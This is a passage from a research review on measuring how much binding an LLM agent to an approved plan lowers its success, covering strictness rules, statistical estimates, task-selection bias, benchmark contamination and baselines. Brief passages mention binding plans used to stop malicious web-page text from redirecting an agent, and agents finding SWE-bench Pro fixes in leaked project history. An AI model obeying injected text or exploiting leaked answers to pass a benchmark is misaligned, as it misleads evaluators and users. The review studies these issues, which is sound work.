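Another option is to have the planner write several plans and choose the one that does best in trial runs. The final measurement then needs fresh runs, because the winning plan may only have been lucky. Suppose ten plans are equally good and each succeeds half the time. If each gets four trial runs, the highest success rate among the ten will average about 86%, but the chosen plan will still succeed 50% of the time in new runs. Choosing a separate winner for each task can also reveal the answer. In the two-module example, the trials would select "repair A" when the bug is in A and "repair B" when it is in B. The choice should therefore be between general planning methods, not between guesses about a particular task.

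Yang and colleagues developed an automatic check for leaked answers that researchers could adapt. It collects distinctive names and precise numbers that appear in the hidden tests or reference solution but not in the material available to the model that rewrites the skill. The check rejects a rewritten skill that introduces one of these numbers or two of these names. For a coding plan, the available material would have to include everything the planner could read in the repository. Otherwise, the check would reject names that the planner had legitimately found.

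The check misses answers stated in ordinary words, such as "the bug is in module B". To look for these, researchers could ask a model to write the patch without access to the code, once from the issue description alone and once with the plan added. If the model succeeds much more often with the plan, the plan probably contains a large part of the solution. A skilled planner might still have worked that out from the code without being given the answer, so researchers would also need to check what information the planner had access to when it wrote the plan.

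## Changing how strictly the plan binds

To measure the adherence cost, a researcher has to keep the plan and the executor the same and change only the rule for how closely the executor must follow the plan. Many such rules are possible, and they can reduce performance by widely different amounts.

### Degrees of strictness

Several options are stricter than advice that the executor may ignore but looser than software that blocks any action outside the plan. A scaffold can repeat the plan at intervals so it doesn't get lost among error messages and file contents. It can require someone's approval before the executor departs from the plan, or let a planner rewrite the remaining steps at set points. It can also give the executor the steps in order without checking each action.

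The two-module example shows how much the results can vary. The perfect log reader receives the plan "repair A", which is right in 60% of cases. The table shows what might happen in the other 40%, using invented figures for how the executor responds to reminders and how often the approver agrees.

| Rule | When the logs point to module B | Success | Adherence cost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | The executor repairs B | 100% | 0 |
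| Reminders | The executor gives in and repairs A half the time | 80% | 20 |
| Departures with approval | The approver allows nine requests in ten | 96% | 4 |
| Replanning after the logs are open | The planner changes the plan to "repair B" | 100% | 0 |
| Replanning before the logs are open | The plan stays the same | 60% | 40 |
| Software enforcement | The executor has to repair A | 60% | 40 |

Reminders allow the executor to depart from the plan, yet here they lower performance five times as much as a rule that forbids unapproved departures. The approval rule, however, requires the approver to answer a request in 40% of runs. Replanning lowers performance by either 0 or the full 40 points, depending on whether it happens before or after the useful observation. We can't tell from a study of one of these rules how much the others would lower performance.

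Researchers learn little from testing a rule that the executor ignores, because the success rate will be about the same with and without it. They therefore need to report, for each rule, both how often the executor followed the plan and how often it succeeded.

### From a plan in the prompt to an enforced order

Oota and colleagues compared a loose rule with a much stricter one. They ran three models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B) under three conditions, with three repetitions each. The tasks came from ALFWorld, SWE-bench Verified, WebArena (204 tasks used) and Mind2Web (1,341 website tasks).

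In the first condition, the model had no plan and chose one action at a time. In the second, it picked a planning pattern, wrote a plan and received that plan in its prompt, but worked in the same step-by-step loop as before. In the third, a separate program for each pattern controlled the run. There were four patterns:

- Predefined: the planner writes a complete plan, and the program passes its steps to the executor one by one without replanning.
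- Sequential: the program also passes on one step at a time, but a replanner may revise the remaining steps after each one.
- Hierarchical: the planner splits the task into subgoals and those into smaller jobs, which the program gives to workers.
- Search: the planner writes up to four alternative plans, the executor tries each from a fresh start, and a judge model picks the best result.

When the plan was only in the prompt, agents followed its structure in 22–45% of runs on ALFWorld, Mind2Web and SWE-bench, except for Gemma on SWE-bench, which did so in 12%. Agents followed complicated plans least often. On ALFWorld, they followed 31–49% of sequential plans but only 1–11% of hierarchical ones.

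The table gives success rates in per cent. Oota and colleagues obtained the last three columns by running every pattern on every task, regardless of which pattern the model would have picked.

| Benchmark and model | No plan | Plan in prompt | Predefined | Sequential | Best pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 55.6 | 63.3 | 91.8 (search) |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.6 | 53.5 | 54.0 | 55.0 | 66.2 | 79.6 (search) |
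| ALFWorld, Gemma-4 | 11.2 | 15.3 | 51.5 | 55.0 | 60.0 (hierarchical) |
| Mind2Web, DeepSeek-V4 | 5.8 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 5.7 (search) |
| Mind2Web, Qwen3.6 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 5.2 (search) |
| Mind2Web, Gemma-4 | 5.1 | 4.3 | 14.7 | 11.4 | 14.7 (predefined) |
| SWE-bench, DeepSeek-V4 | 38.4 | 36.0 | 37.2 | 39.5 | 44.2 (hierarchical) |
| SWE-bench, Qwen3.6 | 17.9 | 22.3 | 30.3 | 23.9 | 33.0 (hierarchical) |
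| SWE-bench, Gemma-4 | 12.7 | 12.6 | 24.7 | 17.0 | 29.0 (hierarchical) |
| WebArena, DeepSeek-V4 | 45.5 | 47.2 | 37.2 | 38.9 | 58.0 (search) |
| WebArena, Qwen3.6 | 33.2 | 33.8 | 36.4 | 31.5 | 57.7 (search) |
| WebArena, Gemma-4 | 31.8 | 30.4 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.8 (hierarchical) |

Putting a plan in the prompt changed success by between −2.4 and +4.4 points, so the information value of these plans was small. The best pattern did far better for some models, raising DeepSeek-V4's success from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench. If strictness were the only difference, the adherence cost would be about −44 and −8 points, meaning that binding an agent to its plan improves its performance.

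But the conditions differ in much more than strictness. On ALFWorld, the search program gave DeepSeek-V4 an average of 3.3 attempts per task, while the agent with the plan in its prompt got one. Giving the planless agent three attempts closed only part of the gap, however. The search program also discards every plan but one after seeing the results, which isn't plan adherence in the usual sense. The hierarchical program had a single attempt but generally called the model more often than the simple loop.

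The best pattern also has an advantage because Oota and colleagues identified it from the same results they report. A fairer comparison uses the runs in which the model chose its own pattern, as it did when the plan was only in its prompt. In those runs, DeepSeek-V4 succeeded on 72% of the ALFWorld tasks and 41.5% of the SWE-bench issues, which reduces the gains to about 24 and 5.5 points. On WebArena it did slightly worse than with the plan in its prompt (46.0% against 47.2%). The models weren't good at choosing patterns either, since shuffling their choices among the tasks would have led to about the same success.

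### What the software enforced

The predefined pattern comes closest to an approved plan, because the planner writes it once and nobody revises it. Compared with the plan in the prompt, it raised DeepSeek-V4's success rate by 7.6 points on ALFWorld, changed it by about a point on Mind2Web and SWE-bench, and lowered it by 10 points on WebArena. Gemma's success rate on ALFWorld rose from 15% to 52%, which stricter adherence alone is unlikely to explain. Gemma's rate was only 11% with no plan and at least 49% under all four programs, so the generic loop probably suited it badly, and giving it one small task at a time may have fixed the problem.

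A more basic difficulty is that the prompts allowed the executors to depart from the plan. On ALFWorld and SWE-bench, Oota and colleagues told the predefined executor that each step was "a HINT, not a rigid script" and that it should ignore any step that didn't fit. They gave the hierarchical and search executors the same permission. The software enforced the order in which it handed out the steps, but not whether the executor followed them. In the two-module example, such an executor would receive "repair A", read the logs and repair B.

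Many runs also ended before the executor had carried out the plan. In the predefined runs on SWE-bench, DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen completed about 30% of their plans' steps and finished the whole plan in 1% of runs. Oota and colleagues still treat all such runs as faithful to the plan's order, because the program can only issue steps in that order. This is a reasonable description of the program, but it isn't evidence that the executor did what the plan required.

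A small change to the predefined program would give a much better test of strictness. Researchers could save the plans and run each one twice through the same program, once with a prompt that allows the executor to ignore a step that doesn't fit and once with a prompt that forbids this. Both runs would have the same plan text, number of attempts and available model calls. Researchers would still need to check how often the executor obeyed.

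### Fixed and revisable plans

The predefined and sequential programs seem to offer a direct test of replanning, since both pass on one step at a time but only the sequential program allows revisions. It did better in seven of the twelve combinations of benchmark and model, and worse in the other five. Replanning helped all three models on ALFWorld, by 3.5 to 11.2 points. An agent there doesn't know where objects are until it finds them, so a fixed plan is often based on guesses about their locations.

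On SWE-bench, replanning helped DeepSeek-V4 by 2.3 points but coincided with losses of 6.4 points for Qwen and 7.7 for Gemma. One reason may be that Oota and colleagues had blocked the agents from running tests, so a replanner couldn't find out whether a patch worked. With that feedback, the sequential program might have done better.

DeepSeek-V4 was the only model that did better with replanning on every benchmark. Without a plan, it also outperformed the other two models on every benchmark except ALFWorld. This fits the theoretical prediction that flexibility helps an executor more if it uses new information well. But the evidence is weak, because DeepSeek-V4's gains outside ALFWorld were only 0.5 to 2.3 points, which could be due to chance.

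The two programs also differ in ways unrelated to replanning. The sequential program was freer to change its plan, but its executor was less free to depart from the current step because it had no permission to ignore one. The sequential planner aimed for two to five steps, while the predefined planner could write up to eight. On ALFWorld, their plans averaged about four and six steps, respectively. Shorter plans leave more decisions to the executor, which could explain part of the sequential program's advantage on ALFWorld.

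### Reminders

Liu and colleagues made a smaller change, putting the standard four-phase plan back into the agent's prompt every five steps and leaving the rest of the scaffold alone. They suspected that agents lose track of a plan as their context fills up, and a reminder should help. Unlike the special programs, reminders don't add attempts or divide the task into separate jobs.

All four models resolved more issues with reminders. The improvement also appeared among issues where three runs of the standard plan had all produced the same outcome. But average compliance rose only for DeepSeek-V3 and stayed about the same for the other three models, so higher compliance can't easily explain why those three resolved more issues.

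According to Liu and colleagues, the reminders stopped agents from drifting into side tasks, such as exploring unrelated directories, and brought them back to the repair. If so, reminding them of the task might have worked as well as reminding them of the plan. Alternatively, the agents may have followed the plan more closely in a way the compliance score didn't measure. An agent that has gone through all four phases can wander around the repository for another fifty steps without lowering its score, as long as those steps count as navigation.

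The same rule also gave the models very different numbers of reminders. Under the standard plan, Devstral-small averaged about 180 transitions between actions per run, and DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 21. If runs with reminders were about as long, Devstral-small received the plan again roughly 36 times and DeepSeek-R1 about four times. A difference in how two models respond to reminders could therefore come from the number of reminders rather than the models' tendency to follow a plan.

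### How often to replan

Another way to vary strictness by degrees is to change how long a plan stays in force. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning When to Plan*, using Llama-3.3-70B in two game-like environments. In one, the agent searched for a target in a network but could see only the nearby part. The other was Crafter, a survival game inspired by Minecraft. They prompted the agent to write a new plan every step, every two steps, every four steps and so on, or never, and ran each version 100 times in each environment.

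Performance peaked at intermediate planning frequencies in both environments. The same general pattern appeared with another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and in a third environment. In the network search, the agent that planned at every step retraced its path more than any other agent. This resembles the Tileworld result, where cautious agents that reconsidered constantly could do worse than bold ones.

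To explain the peak, Paglieri and colleagues weigh the benefit of a new plan against its costs in tokens, time and instability. They write the instability cost as

C = k × f × (1 − Q)

where f is how often the agent replans, Q is the average quality of its plans from 0 to 1, and k sets the scale. Replanning is harmless in this respect if every plan is perfect. If the plans are mediocre, each new one may send the agent in a different direction. On the other side, an old plan gets less useful as the agent acts and the situation changes, which they call plan drift.

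A simple model with invented numbers shows what this means for measuring strictness. Suppose an agent replans every n steps. Instability costs 8/n points of success, and drift costs one point for each step of the plan's average age, which is (n − 1)/2. The total loss is then

loss = 8/n + (n − 1)/2

Replanning at every step loses 8 points, replanning every 4 steps loses 3.5, and replanning every 16 steps loses 8 again. The measured effect of longer commitment therefore depends on which two intervals a researcher compares. Moving from 1 step to 4 gains 4.5 points, moving from 4 to 16 loses 4.5, and moving from 1 to 16 makes no difference.

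The real experiment doesn't isolate commitment either. An agent that replans more often also writes more reasoning before it acts and has a longer context to read, and Paglieri and colleagues mention both as possible reasons for the decline. Nothing made the agent follow its plan between revisions, so the interval measures how long the plan stayed in the prompt, and the agent may have abandoned it much sooner.

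They also trained a smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, to decide when to plan. Prompting alone hadn't worked, because models told to plan only when necessary tended to plan always or never. The trained agent scored slightly higher than the 70-billion-parameter model (0.387 against 0.379) and generated 85% fewer tokens. According to a judge model, the agent completed 20% of its plans and replaced 41% for good reasons. If a person had to approve every new plan, an agent like this would have to either request approval constantly or continue with many plans it would otherwise replace.

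Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PilotRL*, took the opposite approach and had the planner revise the remaining steps after every action. With three untrained models, this raised the average score by about 4 to 8 points over agents that reasoned before each action but had no overall plan. This is compatible with the peak at intermediate frequencies, because the study didn't compare against less frequent revision. Revising an existing plan may also cause less instability than writing a new one. A judge model scored efficiency as well as completion, so the scores aren't pure success rates.

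Lu and colleagues also trained executors to follow their plans. In the first of three training stages, a judge model gave each action 2 points if it fully complied with the current step of the plan, 1 if it partly complied and 0 if it didn't. Leaving out this stage lowered the average score from 69.6 to 66.7. But the stage also rewarded correct formatting and completed tasks, and the other stages got more training when it was left out, so the difference can't be attributed to adherence alone. The plan was never more than one action old, which made it much safer to obey than one that a person approved before the agent started.

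### Dividing the change in success by the change in adherence

None of these rules produces perfect adherence, but random assignment can still give an estimate of what adherence does. The researcher assigns runs at random to a looser or a stricter rule and measures both success and adherence under each. An intention-to-treat analysis gives the effect of the rule, and dividing that by the change in adherence gives an estimate of the effect of adherence itself:

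effect of adherence = (S₁ − S₀) / (A₁ − A₀)

Here S is the success rate, A is the share of runs that follow the plan, and the subscripts 1 and 0 stand for the stricter and looser rules. Statisticians call the assigned rule an instrumental variable because it changes adherence independently of task difficulty.

If reminders raise adherence from 60% to 80% and success falls from 50% to 47%, the estimated effect of adherence on success is −3 / 0.2 = −15 percentage points, because the whole loss comes from the fifth of runs that the reminders changed.

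This argument needs four assumptions. The assignment must be random, which is easy to arrange with software. The stricter rule must change adherence, and it must not make any run less adherent. The rule also must not affect success except by changing adherence, which is often the hardest condition to meet.

Reminders probably violate that last condition, since they also refocus the agent on its task. Suppose refocusing adds 2 points to success regardless of adherence. The loss from adherence is then 5 points instead of 3, and the correct estimate is −5 / 0.2 = −25 points. Dividing by 0.2 turns the 2-point side effect into a 10-point error. If adherence hardly changes, as for three of the models that Liu and colleagues tested, the estimate can be impossibly large. A 2-point gain in success divided by a 1-point gain in adherence would give an effect of 200 points, but a success rate can't change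 by more than 100.

A better comparison group would also receive reminders, but of the task description instead of the plan. If both kinds of reminder had the same length and appeared at the same steps, any general benefit of refocusing should be about equal in both groups. If software blocks actions, the researcher could instead give back the turns those actions use up.

Random errors in labelling adherence make the effect look smaller in a simple correlation but larger here, because they shrink the denominator, the measured rise in adherence. If 18% of the adherence labels are wrong in each group, a true rise of 20 points is measured as 12.8, and the estimated effect goes from −15 to about −23 points.

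The estimate is also imprecise. With 1,000 independent runs under each rule, the 95% interval around −15 points would extend from about −37 to +7. Detecting the underlying 3-point drop in success with 80% power would take about 4,350 runs per rule. A rule that changed adherence by 40 points instead of 20 would halve the error in the estimate, so strong rules give more precise estimates than gentle ones.

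The predefined program changed the plan itself and how the executor worked, as well as how strictly the plan was enforced, so comparing it with the plan in the prompt does not give a credible estimate of the effect of adherence. For DeepSeek-V4, the share of runs that kept their structure rose from 27% to a nominal 100% on ALFWorld and from 68% to 100% on WebArena. The formula would then give a gain from adherence of about 10 points on ALFWorld and a loss of about 31 on WebArena. If only the 59% of predefined ALFWorld runs that completed their whole plan count as adherent, the ALFWorld gain becomes 24 points.

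Even a sound estimate applies only to the runs whose behaviour the rule changed. A reminder may be enough for an executor that had forgotten the plan, while only a software block would stop one that had found good evidence against it. Testing several rules on the same plans would show whether this difference matters. If reminders raise adherence from 60% to 80% and lower performance by 3 points, and enforcement raises adherence from 80% to 100% and lowers performance by another 12, the runs changed by enforcement lost four times as much as those changed by reminders. Those executors may have had better reasons to depart from the plan, or enforcement may have harmed them in some other way. Reading the blocked actions would help to tell which.

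## Which tasks are counted

Every success rate in these experiments is an average over tasks, so the measured cost depends on which tasks are included. The results are especially misleading if the researcher picks tasks based on performance in one of the two conditions.

### Tasks that always failed without a plan

Zambrano and colleagues tested whether planning lets web agents do tasks they otherwise can't. They had five models attempt each of 381 WebArena tasks five times without a plan, and kept the 158 tasks on which all 25 attempts failed. They ran these hard tasks in PlanAhead, a set-up in which one model writes a fixed plan from the task description and a screenshot, and a second model or another copy of the first carries it out. They ran each task five times in each of 36 configurations, which combined nine pairs of models with four plan formats. Depending on the configuration, the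 agents solved between 2.5% and 10.7% of the hard tasks at least once.

Zambrano and colleagues credit planning with all of these successes, because no agent without a plan had solved any of the tasks. But 25 failures don't prove that a task is impossible. Suppose an agent has a 4% chance of solving a task on each run, whether or not it has a plan. The probability that the task survives the filter is

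0.96^25 ≈ 0.36

and the probability that at least one of the next five runs succeeds is

1 − 0.96^5 ≈ 0.18

More than a third of such tasks would count as hard, and planning would seem to make 18% of them solvable even if it had no effect.

All the configurations together solved 45 of the 158 tasks, but that total is even weaker evidence, because each task had at least 180 runs with a plan and only 25 without. If a task had a 1% chance of being solved in any run, with or without a plan, all 25 runs without a plan would fail 78% of the time, and the task would pass the filter. At least one of 180 later runs would then solve it 84% of the time.

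The study's own data suggest how much of the result is luck. After one run per model, 188 tasks were unsolved, and after five runs per model, 158 were. Agents without a plan solved the other 30 just by trying again, an average of 7 or 8 tasks for each extra round of five attempts. Later rounds should solve fewer because the easier tasks are already gone, so a sixth round without a plan would probably have solved about 7 of the 158 tasks at most. Twelve of the 36 configurations solved 7 or fewer.

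Luck probably doesn't explain everything, though. A task with a 4% chance of success per run, if solved at least once in five runs, is solved 1.1 times on average. In PlanAhead, the solved tasks succeeded in 30% to 85% of their five runs, or roughly 1.5 to 4 times. The configuration that solved the most tasks, 17, succeeded in 47% of its runs on them. These runs weren't fully independent, because the executor's temperature was zero and the runs differed mainly in their plans. An agent given similar plans could have repeated the same lucky success. But near-identical runs give an agent fewer separate chances to get lucky, so it should have solved fewer tasks by luck.

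The success rate over all runs avoids this problem, because similarity between runs doesn't change its expected value. Averaged over the 36 configurations, 2.9% of runs with a plan succeeded. The rate at which the hard set was shrinking implies that about 1% of further runs without a plan would succeed. Planning therefore probably helped on these tasks, but only by about two percentage points. This estimate is rough, since the runs without a plan used a different mix of models and a temperature of 0.4.

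Rerunning the same 158 tasks without a plan would give a much better answer. Five runs of each task for each of the three executors, at the same temperature as before, would add 2,370 runs to the 28,440 used for the fixed plans.

Fresh runs would remove the effect of luck, but the sample would still contain almost no tasks on which a plan could do harm. Zambrano and colleagues never tested plans on the 209 tasks of medium difficulty, which agents without a plan solved in some attempts but not all. A drop of just over two points on those tasks would cancel the gain on the hard ones, even if planning caused the full 2.9%. They did test the 14 easiest tasks, which every model had solved every time, so a plan could only lower the score. Most plans did no harm, but Qwen failed two of these tasks in all five runs when its plan was a narrative paragraph. Zambrano and colleagues report that detailed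 plans sometimes made executors search for exact words when a more flexible approach would have worked.

*Second Thoughts* (2026) compared an agent with and without planning from 1,800 saved points in its environment. Without planning, the agent failed from 1,054 points and succeeded from the other 746. Planning turned 25 of the failures into successes and 31 of the successes into failures. A study that kept only the failures would report a gain of 2.4 percentage points from planning, and one that kept only the successes would report a loss of 4.2. Over all 1,800 points, planning lowered the success rate by 0.3 percentage points.

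### Tasks that one condition had already solved

Liu and colleagues selected tasks in the opposite direction when they repeated their coding experiments on SWE-bench Pro. Their four models solved very few of the benchmark's 266 Python tasks, so the researchers kept only the 31 that at least one model had solved under the standard plan.

This filter favours the standard plan. Suppose each model has a 10% chance of solving a task with any plan or none. At least one of the four models then solves the task 34% of the time. Among the tasks that pass, the runs used for selection have an average success rate of 29% (0.1 / 0.34), while new runs without a plan still succeed 10% of the time. The plan appears to add 19 percentage points even though it has no effect. The filter also excludes any task that these models could solve only without the plan.

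Liu and colleagues used the 31 tasks mainly to study compliance, for which this bias matters less. Anyone comparing success rates on these tasks would first need to rerun the standard plan. The measured drop in compliance may also be too small, because the filter removed the 235 tasks that no model had solved, and agents may follow the plan even less on those.

On SWE-bench Verified, the researchers also tested each plan on only the issues whose outcome had been the same in three runs of the standard plan. This left between 287 and 401 of the 497 issues, depending on the model. If an issue with a 20% chance of success passes this filter, it almost always counts as a failure for the standard plan, so another plan with the same 20% chance looks better. On issues with an 80% chance, the other plan looks worse. These errors cancel if the two kinds of issue are equally common, but a model that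 fails most issues probably has more with a low chance of success, which makes the other plans look better overall. The filter also removes borderline issues, where a change of plan is most likely to affect the outcome.

Selecting tasks that the free agent has solved makes plans look much worse. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tested strictly binding plans on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 desktop tasks. A planner wrote a complete plan with branches before seeing the screen, and software blocked any action outside it, so that malicious text on a web page couldn't give the agent new instructions. Some tests used sets of 60, 76 or 109 tasks. These sizes match the number of tasks that each of three free agents had solved, excluding 30 that OSWorld counts as successes by default.

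For example, the agent UI-TARS-1.5-7B solved 60 tasks without a binding plan. With one, it solved 25 of those 60 in one attempt, an apparent loss of 58 percentage points. But on all 339 tasks that OSWorld can check, it solved 51 with a binding plan and 60 without, a loss of only 2.7 points. Counting only the original 60 tasks leaves out roughly 26 that the agent solved only when it had a plan. Some of those gains may have come from the planner, which was a much stronger model than UI-TARS.

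### Tasks that can be planned in advance

A study can also favour plans by using only tasks whose steps are predictable. Some tasks can't be fully planned in advance. For example, if a user asks an agent to follow the instructions in a document, a planner that hasn't read the document can't list the steps.

Tasks that can be planned still differ greatly in how much the planner has to anticipate. Foerster and colleagues found that plans for AgentDojo's simulated applications averaged about 5 tool calls and 4 branches. Their plans for OSWorld averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, and about half of each plan was fallbacks that the agent didn't use on a given run. Of the 60 tasks, UI-TARS solved 35 within three attempts when the planner was told to include checks and fallbacks, and 11 when it wasn't. Researchers who tested only on AgentDojo could therefore conclude that a short plan is enough,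 although the same kind of plan would do badly on a real desktop.

Advance planning works well when the question already determines the steps. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani et al., 2026) compares complete plans with step-by-step action on questions about structured databases and Wikipedia. To find out whether Google or Instagram's parent company has more employees, an agent has to identify the parent company, look up both numbers and compare them, whatever the numbers turn out to be.

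In 17 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, the accuracy of the two methods differed by less than 4 points. In two of the other three, Gemini 3 Flash did 15 and 17 points worse when it acted step by step, partly because it kept repeating the same tool calls. Longer chains of steps lowered accuracy for both methods but usually didn't widen the gap between them, and less forgiving tools didn't consistently favour step-by-step action.

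However, these plans weren't strictly binding, because the agent could write a new one whenever a tool call failed. Otani and colleagues also expect step-by-step action to remain useful for exploratory tasks. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, finds that planning in advance works while the environment stays predictable but breaks down as uncertainty grows. The near-zero difference in accuracy shouldn't be applied to debugging, where an agent often learns what to do next only by investigating.

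### Tasks the model may have seen in training

A free agent may solve an issue by remembering a fix from training, as Liu and colleagues suggested, which makes following a plan look more harmful to performance than it would be on new bugs. Memorisation is common on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that many of these studies use. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave four models parts of its issue descriptions without any of the code. Every model showed clear signs of having seen more than 65% of the tasks and could recall specific parts of the patch or tests for more than 18%.

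The researchers then disguised the repositories by renaming files and functions, reordering the code and rewriting parts of it, without changing the bug. They also reworded the issue descriptions. Success fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points, and over 80% of the agents' extra actions went into exploring the code. The same disguise didn't lower success on tasks created after the models' release, so the drop probably came from losing familiar cues rather than from harder tasks. Some of a free agent's apparent skill at finding bugs therefore probably comes from memory.

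Memorisation can also help the planner. A generic four-phase plan can't contain a remembered fix, so memorisation makes the free agent look better by comparison. But if the same model writes a specific plan, it may name the right file from memory, and the executor then loses little by having to follow that plan. Published solutions can help the planner in the same way without memorisation. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a manual check in which about a third of successful patches had a solution in the issue text or comments, where a planner could copy it.

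Contamination also varies with task difficulty. *BenchChecker* (2026) removed contaminated tasks from SWE-bench Verified and recalculated the scores of the top ten submissions. The scores fell by more than 20% on tasks rated at one to four hours of work, and by less than 10% on shorter ones. If a study finds that plans hurt most on the hardest tasks, memorised fixes may be part of the reason.

An agent can even find the answer during the run. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that the public SWE-bench Pro environments included later versions of the code, so an agent could find the fix by searching the project's history. Removing this history lowered Claude Opus 4.6's success rate from 57.45% to 50.58%. If a plan didn't include searching the history, an agent required to follow it would have missed the fix, and a researcher could have mistaken the resulting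 difference in success rates for an adherence cost.

According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), OpenAI has stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified because of contamination, and Anthropic leaves out tasks that show signs of memorisation. A study of adherence could also leave out such tasks if it identified them before comparing the two conditions, though using new or disguised tasks would be safer.

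### Short tasks

Short tasks leave little time for a plan to fail. Suppose each step has a 2% chance of a surprise that makes the plan fail, a bound agent can't recover, a free agent recovers 80% of the time, and nothing else causes failure.

| Steps in the task | Free agent succeeds | Bound agent succeeds | Loss from binding (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98.0% | 90.4% | 7.6 |
| 50 | 81.8% | 36.4% | 45.4 |
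| 100 | 67.0% | 13.3% | 53.7 |
| 300 | 30.0% | 0.2% | 29.8 |

The same rule produces a small loss on five-step tasks and a very large one on 100-step tasks. The loss shrinks again on the longest tasks because the free agent also fails most of them. A benchmark can therefore hide this loss if its tasks are too easy or too hard. Li and colleagues included one group of tasks easy enough that Gemini succeeded in every run without a plan, so adding one could not raise its score.

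Real plans probably also get worse as they get longer. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) asked models to predict either their next action or their next three, and every model was correct less often when predicting three.

Carrying out a long plan is difficult even if the plan is perfect. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, then named a word in each turn. The model had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total. Most models got the first step right almost every time. But when answering without reasoning first, even the best of the Qwen and Gemma models tested was more likely than not to make a mistake within 15 turns. Models that reasoned before answering lasted much longer, and GPT-5 managed more than 2,100 steps.

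Nothing in this task could have made the plan wrong, so the failures were execution errors. A study of long tasks needs a comparison agent that is free to depart from the plan and works on tasks of the same length. Otherwise, the study could wrongly attribute such errors to plan adherence.

A plan's information may also be more valuable on longer tasks. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) gave customer-service agents either a prewritten plan or the same number of shuffled words from the company's policy. The plan raised success by 13.0 points on the more complex tasks and by 2.1 on the simpler ones. This split covers only 23 tasks, and the paper calls the result exploratory. If it holds, the information value and the adherence cost could both be large on long tasks and nearly cancel out, leaving a total cost close to zero.

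### Choosing tasks before comparing results

Researchers can avoid most of these biases by choosing the tasks before they see results from either condition. If they need runs to find tasks of suitable difficulty, they should use those runs only for selection and compare the conditions on new ones. Before choosing tasks, they should decide which kinds of task the result is meant to cover, because new runs can't correct for a benchmark that contains only predictable tasks.

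Reporting the result with and without a filter also helps. Zhang and colleagues limited their main analysis to tasks that seemed to require changing a customer's records, and found that the plan raised success by 7.17 points. With every task included, the gain was 7.58 points, so that filter made little difference. They also left out a model that never succeeded without a plan, but reported its results separately.

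Dropping tasks that fail under every condition is less harmful, because those tasks add nothing to the difference between conditions, but it does make the difference look larger. If a plan lowers success by 1 percentage point over 100 tasks, and 90 of them fail under every condition, the loss on the remaining 10 is 10 percentage points. Researchers should report how many tasks they dropped so that readers can calculate the difference over the full set.

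Finally, studies should report the performance loss by difficulty, grouping tasks by their features or by results from separate runs. In the example with surprises, a benchmark with 90% five-step tasks and 10% fifty-step tasks would show an average loss of 11 points. With the proportions reversed, the loss would be 42 points. If a study reports the two groups separately, someone whose agent mostly does long tasks can calculate the average for their own mix.

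## Which free-acting baseline is fair

After settling on the tasks, researchers still have to choose which free-acting agent to compare with the bound one, and there are at least six candidates. The table compares an invented success rate for each with that of a bound executor that succeeds on 60% of the same tasks.

| Free-acting baseline | Success | Apparent cost of the bound run (points) | Question it answers |
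|---|---|---|---|
| Executor with no plan | 58% | −2 | Is the whole arrangement of planning, approving and binding worth having? |
| Executor with irrelevant text as long as the plan | 55% | −5 | Does the bound run do better than one with extra text but no plan? |
| Executor with its own plan, which it may revise | 66% | 6 | How does an approved, fixed plan compare with ordinary planning? |
| Executor with the approved plan as advice | 68% | 8 | How much does the binding rule lower success? |
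| Planner acting alone | 72% | 12 | Would it be better to let the planner do the work? |
| Best free-acting system available | 78% | 18 | How much success does a buyer give up by choosing the bound agent? |

All six results can be correct at once, so a company selling the bound agent could truthfully advertise a gain of 2 points while a competitor reports, just as truthfully, a loss of 18.

### What each baseline isolates

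The adherence cost here is 8 points, the difference between the run bound to the approved plan and the run given the same plan as advice. Only this comparison isolates the cost, because the two runs differ only in whether the model must follow the plan. Comparing the bound run with the run that has no plan measures the net effect of planning and approval. The plan's information adds 10 points and binding removes 8, for a net gain of 2. This net effect is useful for deciding whether to adopt planning and approval at all, but it is a poor measure of binding's effect, partly because a model without a plan still follows the workflow it learned in training.

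An executor that can revise its own plan is a realistic baseline, since many agents already work this way. But this baseline changes who wrote the plan, whether it was approved and whether it can be revised, so the comparison can't show which change caused the 6-point loss. Comparing this baseline with a run that binds the executor to its own first plan would show the effect of freezing the plan.

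Irrelevant text serves as a placebo. In the table, it lowers success from 58% to 55%, perhaps because it distracts the executor. Success with the plan as advice is 13 points higher than with the placebo, so the plan's information value of 10 points is a 13-point benefit from its content minus a 3-point loss from having more to read.

A placebo can also change how much work an agent does. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), a method for comparing teams of agents with single models, tested a debate among five copies of a model against a placebo that replaced their messages with text about other questions, cut or repeated to the same length. When each copy held only part of the evidence, the real debate scored 18.2% and the placebo 24.8%, where random guessing would score 25%. But the placebo runs used 48% more tokens, so matching the length of the messages didn't equalize the computation.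 Researchers who give a coding agent a placebo plan should therefore also check how many turns the agent takes.

Comparing against the planner acting alone matters most when the planner is the stronger model. In Liu's experiment with a Claude Sonnet manager and a GPT-5 mini worker, the pair scored 11 points higher than the worker alone but only 2 points higher than the manager alone. The 11 points therefore overstate the gain for someone who already has access to the manager, though splitting the job could still make sense if the worker is much cheaper.

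The best available system differs from the bound agent in almost everything, including the model. Comparing the two helps a buyer, but the result can change with every new release.

The software that hands out a plan may need its own control. In *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, Santos (2026) compared a single agent with several set-ups in which a coordinating program assigned five tax decisions to between one and five workers. The one-worker version made it possible to separate the effect of the coordinating program from that of dividing the work. The equivalent for plans would be to run the free executor through the software that hands out the plan, with "complete the task" as the only step. If the executor does worse there than in its usual loop, the software is lowering performance even without a restrictive plan.

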